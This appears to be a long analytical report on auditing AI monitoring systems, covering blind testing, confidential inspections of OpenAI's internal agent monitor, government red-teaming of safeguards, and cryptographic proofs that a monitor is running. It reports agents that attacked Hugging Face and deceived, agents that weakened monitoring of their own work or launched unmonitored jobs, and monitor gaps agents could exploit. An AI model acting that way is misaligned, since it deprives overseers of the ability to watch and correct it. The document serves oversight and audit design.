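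According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic tested its model by identifying sepsis partly from billing codes and dating its onset from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients. In a later study, reported in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatments or tests.

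Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes its reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Epic said doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at another hospital group, Prisma Health, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

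The point about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have added to the 1,709 misses, and it wouldn't have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic had a better case for doubting that one hospital's result applies everywhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies totaling 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's, but with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

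Outside testing can support a developer's claims as well as undermine them. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), also led by Wong, was the first large independent test of this version. It followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same visits, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

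The new version still behaved differently at each health system. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, and between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. The researchers calculated the 60% without patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases were counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of the cases there (0.70 × 0.60).

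The new version's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested this version on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition used for reporting hospital quality, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A developer could truthfully quote any of these, so the auditor of an AI monitor should settle the definition of harm before anyone sees a result.

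Dutta and colleagues stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. In the four-site study, the alerts were live, and a doctor who saw one might have ordered the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch. Reviewers at an AI company could introduce the same error by judging a session more harshly because the monitor had flagged it.

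### Whether black-box access is enough

The Michigan researchers measured the sepsis model's failures from its scores, but to explain those failures they needed to know how Epic had developed the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that AI auditors need both this kind of background information (outside-the-box access) and access to the system's inner workings (white-box access).

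The paper gives three reasons for white-box access. Algorithms that can use a model's internals are better at finding inputs that make it fail, and do so with less effort, than algorithms that can use only its outputs. Tools for interpreting those internals help auditors diagnose a failure. Auditors who can train the model further may uncover knowledge that it doesn't normally show, or risks that would appear if somebody modified it later. The paper also describes ways to limit the security risks of such access.

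For a monitor, the outside-the-box information may be the more valuable of the two. If the software drops the end of long sessions, an auditor with a diagram of the system could notice this in an afternoon. A tester with black-box access would find the problem only by including long sessions where the harm comes late, and would then have to work out why the monitor missed it.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree that outputs alone aren't enough. A model may behave differently in different settings, and testers can't try them all, whereas its internals may reveal a harmful capability that never appeared in a test. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. It provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any system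 design, and lets auditors repeat a query as often as they like. The two positions are compatible because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied the disagreement experimentally. They trained small neural networks to audit other models, varying the auditor's level of access to each model, the number of queries it could make, and the size of the auditing network, which they used as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation.

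| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to another input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
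| Size of auditing network, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain the information the auditor needs.

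An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions detected swapped answers no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. The developer had picked a plausible answer from a similar input, and nothing in the answer revealed the swap. When the auditor could also see the model's scores and hidden layers, its AUC rose by about 0.19 on average.

In the lie-detection task, transcripts and access to hidden layers could partly substitute for each other. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.90. One with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer reached 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and that layer reached 0.98. For Mistral, one of the four language models, more transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers. A larger auditing network helped little.

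The lie detectors also did badly on unfamiliar cases. With full access and all the transcripts, their AUC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new types. More training data often made this worse, probably because the detectors had learned features specific to the first type of lie. These detectors are simple monitors, so their failure is direct evidence that a monitor's good score on familiar harms may not carry over to new ones.

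Goyal and colleagues audited models, not monitors, and two of their three tasks used tiny classifiers with only five inputs. They also warn that their results may not represent other audits, and that better methods could get more out of the same resources. Still, estimating a monitor's detection rate looks most like their fairness task, because both are averages of outputs. An auditor who can't get more access might do nearly as well with more test cases, as long as the answers come from the real monitor.

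### When the company recognises the test

Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor's cases get the same treatment as everyone else's. A company that knows which cases are tests could lower the threshold for them, send them to a more expensive scoring model, or have its best reviewers read each one. The auditor would see an excellent detection rate and could not tell that ordinary sessions get weaker monitoring.

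Monitoring during a test can differ from normal monitoring even if nobody intends it to. Engineers may exclude test accounts from random sampling so that every test case gets read, or route the auditor's traffic to a separate server so that it doesn't disrupt real work. Reviewers who know that a test is running that week may open alerts faster than usual.

Blind submission is designed to prevent special treatment. The auditor sends the cases through ordinary accounts, so the staff and software that handle them can't tell them from real sessions. With random submission, the auditor also sends the cases in random order and at unpredictable times. If 300 cases are spread over a year, the company gets about 25 a month, some at night or during holidays, and can't prepare for a particular week. To be sure of handling every test case well, it would have to handle all its traffic well.

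The test cases must also look real. A synthetic session may be too tidy, or refer to a project that doesn't exist. The auditor can check beforehand by mixing test cases with real sessions and asking people to pick out the tests. If they do no better than chance, the monitoring staff probably won't be able to tell them apart either, although software might detect a pattern that people miss.

An auditor can measure how much special treatment matters by submitting half of the cases openly and half blind. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of 150 open cases and 80% of 150 blind ones. If both groups contain the same mix of cases, a gap that wide would almost never arise by chance, and the blind rate is the better estimate of how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

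Blind tests need some cooperation from the company. Outsiders usually can't start sessions on its internal agents, so an embedded evaluator or a few trusted employees have to place the test cases. Somebody senior must also know about the test and be able to call off the response, or a false emergency could halt real work or bring in the police. The more people who know, the more likely the monitoring team is to hear about it.

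A blind test also covers only the version of the monitor that was running at the time. The auditor has to repeat the test after any major change, and would need other evidence, such as attestation, to know that the monitor had changed.

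## Inspection by outsiders under confidentiality

Outsiders who inspect a monitor's code and settings under supervision can find out why it missed a test case and find gaps that no test case would have reached. The public learns much less than the inspectors do, so it has to rely on their judgement and on the terms they accepted.

### How an inspection runs

An inspection begins with a written agreement on its scope, which names the monitor and its version, the activity the monitor should cover, the questions the inspectors will answer, the records they may open, and who may edit their report. To write it properly, the company has to list every place where its agents run, including training runs and tools that one research team built for itself. A public description can omit such places without saying anything false, and a tester who sends cases through the ordinary coding tool will not find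 them.

Inspectors bound by confidentiality usually work in the company's offices or on its devices, often with an escort. Under these conditions, the company may show them files it would never send to anyone outside. But the inspectors can't use their own analysis software unless the company installs it, and an engineer may speak less frankly when a colleague is in the room.

With the code, inspectors can follow one session from the agent's first command to the reviewer's screen and note every condition under which the monitor doesn't run. For instance, the software may abandon a session if the scoring model takes more than 60 seconds to respond. Reading code this way revealed New York's undisclosed DNA rule. Inspectors also need the settings, because a setting can override the code. A program written to read every session will read only one in five if its sampling rate is set to 20%. Inspectors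 can also compare the scoring model's instructions with the public description to see whether they include every harm the company claims to look for.

Inspectors learn from interviews what nobody wrote down, such as which documents are out of date, which alerts reviewers have learned to ignore, and which new tool will go live next month. They might ask two engineers separately what happens to a session when the monitor's queue is full. If the answers differ, at least one engineer is wrong about the system, and the inspectors know which part of the code to read next.

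The code shows what the monitor would do in a given case, but inspectors need logs to find out how often that case occurs. To measure coverage, they compare the monitor's log with the servers' independent count of requests that agents sent to a model. Suppose the servers recorded 1,000,000 requests in a month and the monitor's log has 930,000 entries, which suggests 93% coverage. When the inspectors match the entries by request number, they find that 30,000 are duplicates from retries and another 18,000 ended in an error without a score. The monitor therefore scored 882,000 requests, or about 88%.

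Inspectors may learn more from the 100,000 requests that never reached the monitor than from the percentage. If 80,000 of them came from a single research tool, one repair would close most of the gap. Inspectors who can't match the full logs can trace a random sample instead. If they find 360 of 400 sampled requests in the monitor's log, they can estimate that 90% of all requests reached it, give or take three percentage points.

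The inspectors put their findings in a private report, which can include the file names, settings and exact steps that engineers need to reproduce each weakness. After the company makes its repairs, the inspectors should come back, repeat the attacks and try variations on them, because otherwise outsiders have only the company's word that the repairs work. Even if the repaired monitor flags all 20 of 20 repeated attacks, it could still miss up to about 14% of such attacks.

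### The METR and Redwood Research pilot

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an inspection that followed most of these steps. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research examined the monitor that OpenAI uses on its internal agents. They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered and to find out whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's codebase, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

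Some of METR's findings supported OpenAI's public description. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR verified that the monitor receives everything the agent sees, with minor exceptions, and that it is prompted to look for scheming, sabotage, deception and data theft. Readers of OpenAI's March account could not check its list of what the monitor reads. OpenAI's figures indicated that the monitor failed with an error on fewer than 0.2% of requests.

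The researchers also found several weaknesses that could in principle have let an agent hide some of its actions from the monitor, switch monitoring off or exceed its permissions. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, limits on the researchers' access prevented them from checking whether any agent had done so.

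The inspectors wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Their own managers, the leaders of METR and Redwood Research, received only a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted, and the public got a short summary. The two organisations had agreed to this before the work began, and had given OpenAI the right to remove anything it judged confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had no right to describe what OpenAI removed, although it says it endorses every finding in the summary.

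These terms were stricter than those for METR's spring report on four AI companies, where METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. Readers of the pilot's summary can rely on what it contains but can't judge how serious the omitted findings were. METR presented the exercise as a trial of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency. Both organisations told Reuters, The Straits Times' source, that they expected future evaluations to be more open.

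OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this. The pilot therefore didn't reach the last step, the recheck, at least in public. OpenAI's claim also doesn't cover any weakness it considers to be outside those safeguards.

### Why 99.9%, 99.2% and 75–94% can all be right

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. In October, METR published an estimate that could be as low as 75%. The two percentages are shares of different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI's claim was false.

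METR's wider estimate covers requests that internal agents sent to models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, an interface that connects software to OpenAI's models. Bot Mutiny reports that roughly 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring, with "substantial uncertainty in both directions". For traffic from internal Codex agents, the estimate was 99.2%. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, gives the same two figures.

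| Figure | Share of what | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 99.9% | Internal coding traffic | Up to March 2026 | Monitored, according to OpenAI |
| 99.2% | Internal Codex traffic | Up to 21 July 2026 | Eligible for monitoring |
| 75–94% | Agents' Responses API traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Up to 21 July 2026 | Eligible for monitoring |
| About 10% | Eligible internal Codex traffic | May to July 2026 | Probably not monitored |

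The 99.2% figure is the closest match to OpenAI's claim, since Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The two figures are less than one percentage point apart, but the unmonitored share of 0.8% is eight times OpenAI's 0.1%. The difference could come from the later date, the newer models, or the unit of counting, which OpenAI didn't state.

The wide range comes from including agents other than Codex. Codex's real share of the traffic in METR's wider estimate isn't public, but suppose it was half. A total of 75% would then mean that about 51% of the other half was eligible, because (99.2 + 51) / 2 is about 75. A total of 94% would mean that about 89% of it was. Either way, monitoring of the other agents would have been much less complete, and a figure for coding traffic wouldn't show this. OpenAI's statement could therefore have been accurate and still have misled anyone who took "coding traffic"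 to mean everything its agents do.

Retellings can also change the scope of a finding. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* describes the 75% to 94% as a share of OpenAI's "internal AI agent traffic" from those models, without mentioning the Responses API. But METR's estimate leaves out agents that run on a separate research service, whose traffic volume METR couldn't estimate. If that traffic was large and mostly unmonitored, the share for all agents would be lower than METR's range. The monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the pilot began, although OpenAI staff told METR that it had covered some of them between March and June.

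A request is "eligible" if OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor, but an error, a bug or an overloaded server could still stop it. METR estimated that the monitor probably never read about 10% of eligible Codex traffic between May and July, because it skipped one type of event. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap, and they fixed it during the pilot. The estimate is rough because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed for a better one.

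Multiplying METR's figures for Codex (0.992 × 0.90) suggests that the monitor read roughly 89% of the traffic in those months. This is harder to reconcile with the March claim than the 75% to 94% figure is, because the 89% and the March claim both concern coding agents. The gap may have opened after March, or OpenAI may have counted sessions rather than requests. If the monitor read 90% of the requests in every session, a count of sessions would give full coverage. Neither explanation is confirmed, and an outsider with only the March account would have had no reason to look for one.

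The pilot concentrated on coverage and evasion, so measuring the monitor's detection rate remains a job for seeded tests.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July, the day the pilot began, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A separate outside investigation followed on different terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July, whereas the pilot studied the system meant to monitor them.

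Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the attack. They report that the investigators could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public.

An agreed list of questions protects the company from an open-ended search but stops investigators from following unexpected leads. Critics on a public forum objected that the seven questions left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. An investigator who found signs of similar behaviour in an unrelated project would have had no mandate to pursue them.

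The ban on queries limited what the investigators could learn about causes. Records show what the agents did, but to find out why, investigators would want to rerun the model in the same situation with one thing changed. For example, they could remove the instruction to find security flaws and see whether the model still attacked outside systems. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That makes the restriction look less like an attempt to keep evidence from outsiders.

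The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, including one that had played a small part in the attack, to go through the agents' transcripts. In one case, they found that a model's account of an agent's deception was substantially misleading because it hadn't made clear that the act was malicious. They noticed this on a second look, but they couldn't have looked twice at every transcript in six days. Inspectors who depend on the company's own models need to read a random sample of transcripts by hand and compare it with the models' summaries, just as they would test any other monitor.

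The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to deal with gaps in the data. METR could also state in its post that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. So although the investigators had less time and narrower questions than the pilot's researchers, they could tell the public more about the effect of the redactions.

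### Repeated testing with government institutes

Government bodies have also tested OpenAI's safeguards with help from inside the company, and worked on the repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mentioned earlier. Both bodies and OpenAI take part voluntarily.

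UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and the internal policy that defines misuse. The institute's staff could read the monitoring models' chain of thought, which let them see why a monitor had allowed a request. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the staff could test one part of the system at a time.

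Switching off a model's refusals lets testers measure the monitor behind them, which is hard to do with black-box access. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the monitor catches 80% of the rest. If a black-box tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to the full system, only 50 get past the refusals and test the monitor, and 10 of those get through. With the refusals switched off, all 1,000 requests test the monitor, so the tester gets a much more precise estimate of how much it misses. That estimate might not apply exactly to the full system, because requests that get past the model's refusals could also be harder for the monitor to catch.

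In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two met about once a week through the release of GPT-5 that August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. OpenAI also measured improvements in its monitors using attacks that UK AISI had found against them.

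By the end of this period, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked against the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, so an ordinary user who tried it would probably have been banned first. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. This made the search more efficient, but some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

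The US institute tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The institute's staff learned how the system was built through early access, then attacked the released version in July 2025. They found two new weaknesses that at first seemed impossible to exploit, but after further analysis they turned them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Dismissing the first finding as harmless would have left a serious weakness in place, which is a good reason to let outsiders continue when an early result looks unimportant.

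Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI, whose account doesn't include detection rates from before or after the repairs. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirms that the institutes' work led to specific security improvements. UK AISI says it does such work to inform governments about AI risks and to help developers secure their systems. It can do both without publicly assessing a particular monitor.

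| | Monitoring pilot | Hugging Face investigation | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Coverage and evasion of the monitor of internal agents | The agents' behaviour in the attack | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| Time on the work | Two people, three weeks | Three people, six days | A team, over several months |
| Special access | Code, prompts, documents, interviews | Records of the incident, no queries to the main model | Prototypes, monitors' reasoning, protections switched off |
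| Public account | Short summary, redacted by OpenAI | METR's post, redacted by OpenAI | OpenAI's description |
| Did outsiders retest after repairs? | No | Outside its scope | Yes |

### Small teams, invited inspectors and changing systems

Two people can't read all of the code that a large company runs. There were 16 working days between 21 July and 11 August, so the pilot's two researchers had at most 32 days of work between them. The Hugging Face investigators had about 18. A weakness that inspectors have demonstrated is real whatever the size of the team, but size matters when inspectors find nothing or when readers want to know how many weaknesses remain. The pilot's two outsiders found several new weaknesses in three weeks, which suggests that a longer search would have found more.

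Two inspectors can estimate how many weaknesses they have missed by searching separately at first and then comparing their lists, a method ecologists use to count fish. If one finds eight weaknesses and the other finds six, with four in common, there are about 12 in total (8 × 6 / 4), of which the two have found 10. The true number is probably higher, since both inspectors are likely to find the obvious ones. Still, if the lists hardly overlap, that is a clear sign that many weaknesses remain.

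A more serious objection is that the company chooses its inspectors. OpenAI decided whom to admit, for how long and with what access, and it can choose not to invite them back. An organisation whose work depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody mentions it. The pilot offers some evidence against undue influence, because METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and contradicted the impression its March figure had given. But OpenAI had the final say over the text, so readers can't tell whether the published weaknesses were typical of the 61 pages or milder than the rest.

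Outside auditors whom the company didn't choose would be more independent, but companies are unlikely to give strangers their source code. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of independent auditors with little. The two groups could divide the work, with the embedded evaluators measuring coverage and placing test cases, while the independent auditors write the cases and keep the answer key. A company would then have to influence both groups to produce a flattering result.

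Inspections also go out of date. METR stresses that its findings describe the monitor as it was on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, and that they don't establish the expanded system's coverage. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 75% to 94% as OpenAI's current coverage or to assume that every gap has since closed.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) covers new monitoring gaps that OpenAI disclosed in October. Two agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the monitoring of the systems they were working on. In several other cases, agents had started new jobs without monitoring, so OpenAI was watching the agents but not those jobs. An inspector who had read all the monitor's code in July could have missed these gaps, because the agents themselves were changing what ran and whether a monitor was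 attached to it.

OpenAI says it plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically stop any work that falls short. According to Cross, METR similarly recommends that the company require explicit approval for unmonitored requests, keep a careful count of all its model use, and compare that count with the monitor's logs. If OpenAI made that comparison every day, inspectors wouldn't have to reconstruct past months' coverage from incomplete data. They could check the counting method once, return unannounced to test it, and use the daily results to see how coverage had changed between visits.

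## Proving that the inspected monitor is the one running

Inspectors approve the version of a monitor that a company shows them. After they leave, the public has only the company's word that the same version processes all the traffic. New York's crime laboratory changed its DNA program soon after winning approval for it, and outsiders took about five years to find out. An AI company could likewise switch to a cheaper scoring model after an inspection.

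Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that companies have a commercial reason to have one version evaluated and deploy another, because the version that does best in an evaluation may not be the one that sells best. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI company wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

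Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about it. This helps only if the company can't attach the identifier to a different program. Hash commitments, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs all make that harder.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. A company can hash its monitor's code, instructions, weights and settings, and publish the result as a commitment. Anyone who later receives the files can hash them and compare the result with the published one.

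An outsider can guess a short secret from its hash. If the company hashed only its threshold, an outsider could hash 0.1, 0.2 and so on until one result matched the company's hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and showing the number only to people who check the file.

The company can also hash each file separately, then combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the company show an auditor the settings file and prove that it was included in the published fingerprint, without revealing the code. The company should record the fingerprint in a public log that never deletes entries, so that it can't change the fingerprint's date.

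A fingerprint of the model's weights isn't enough to prove that the inspected monitor is the one running, because a company can change how a system behaves without changing its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic set up its Fable model to respond differently to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. After a public outcry, Anthropic began openly sending these requests to another model.

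Even a commitment to every file doesn't show that the company runs those files. The company could keep the inspected version in an archive and run a different one.

### A chip that signs what it loaded

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't read or alter. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used such an environment to prove that an agent's response had passed through a guardrail, a filter that checks requests and responses.

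When the environment starts, it hashes the program that contains the guardrail. The program then runs the agent on the user's request, applies the guardrail, and hashes the request together with the response. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the agent's developer can't extract. The user verifies the signature against the hardware provider's certificate, then hashes the guardrail program's public code, and the request with the response, to confirm that both hashes match those in the document. Checking the request and response stops a developer from passing off an answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors couldn't detect this substitution from yes-or-no answers alone.

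Jin and colleagues tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document, and the response. The checks caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the environment made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

Users can't hash a closed monitor's code because they don't have it. An inspector who has read the code under confidentiality could calculate the hash and publish it. Outsiders could then compare the hash in every signed statement with the published one.

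The hash covers only what the environment loads at the start. If the monitor later reads its threshold from a settings file, changing the threshold doesn't change the hash. To cover the file, the program must also hash it and include the result in the signed statement. Calls to outside services leave a similar gap. In the guardrail experiments, the language models ran on other companies' servers, so the signed statement covered the code that called the models but not the models themselves.

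*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique to whole safety tests. The company sends its encrypted model to the environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log. Users who later talk to the model in such an environment get a signed statement that links each reply to the tested model and its score.

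Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Working without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the protection then slightly more than doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost, but they didn't measure this.

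Anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the company that provides the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the same test on several providers' hardware would let sceptics choose which provider to trust. But each added provider is another place where a break-in could expose the model or the test questions.

### Proving a score without showing the model

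With a zero-knowledge proof, the company commits to its model, runs the model on a session, and produces a file that proves the score came from the committed model. Anyone can check the file, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware.

To make the proof, software turns the calculation into equations between polynomials that hold only if every step is correct. The company commits to the values in those equations, and the check then tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

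Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system that also covers training. The company commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor then chooses a calculation to run on the data or the model, and the company publishes the answer with a second proof. The researchers tried this on image classifiers and a small recommender system:

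| Audit | Work covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank an item unfairly low? (within 5 percentage points) | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 percentage point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Did the training images include a copyrighted picture? | 1,020 images | $108 |
| How would different inputs or settings in training change the recommendations? | Training the system twice | $8,456 |

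An auditor could similarly ask how many of 300 test sessions the committed monitor flags. The company would have to disclose the model's architecture, because this system doesn't hide it. The proofs also don't protect against deliberately corrupted training data.

### From a commitment to a later check

Suppose the company in the invented example publishes a fingerprint of its version 3.2 monitor on 1 August. The fingerprint begins 7c1e and covers the code, the instructions, the scoring model's weights and a settings file with a threshold of 0.6. On 10 August, inspectors read the files on the company's devices, calculate the fingerprint themselves and report that they examined version 7c1e.

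The monitor runs in a trusted execution environment, which hashes all four parts. For every session, the hardware signs a statement containing the monitor's fingerprint, the session number, a hash of the session record and the score.

On 16 September the reviewers are falling behind, so an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8. The fingerprint now begins with b05d, but nobody announces the change.

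In October an auditor picks 300 of September's sessions at random and asks for their records and signed statements. The signatures are valid and the records match their hashes, but 152 of the statements carry the fingerprint b05d. When the auditor asks what changed, the company shows the settings file and its random number. The hashes of the other three parts match August's, so the threshold is the only difference.

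The auditor now knows that a session scoring 0.7 would have gone to a reviewer on 10 September but not on 20 September. The 82% detection rate from the August test no longer applies. The fingerprint revealed the change but not how much it mattered, because correcting a spelling mistake in the code would also have produced a new fingerprint.

If a zero-knowledge proof replaced the chip's signature, the auditor would check a proof for each score. The company couldn't make a valid proof that version 7c1e had produced a score or verdict if that version would have given a different one.

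### What proofs cost for large models

Proving a large language model's output still takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as producing it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one high-end GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds without a GPU. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

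Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves longer texts from smaller models, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system called zkLLM:

| System | Model size, in parameters | Proving speed | Cost relative to running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 1,024 tokens in 33.6 seconds | 341 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times | No |
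| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times | Yes |

The researchers used different hardware and baselines, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size.

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. At that price, proving a million sessions of that length would cost $64,000, but proving a random 300 would cost about $19. About 19,000 of these proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits a monitor built on an openly released model. The auditor checking the proofs would also see the monitor's instructions, and so would need to be trusted.

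Length is a bigger problem for FlashProve, which handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many agent sessions contain. Sable has proved 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a similar limit for a system from the start-up Attestable, whose published results are preliminary. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token of each reply, but that might be enough for a monitor that answers "flag" or "pass".

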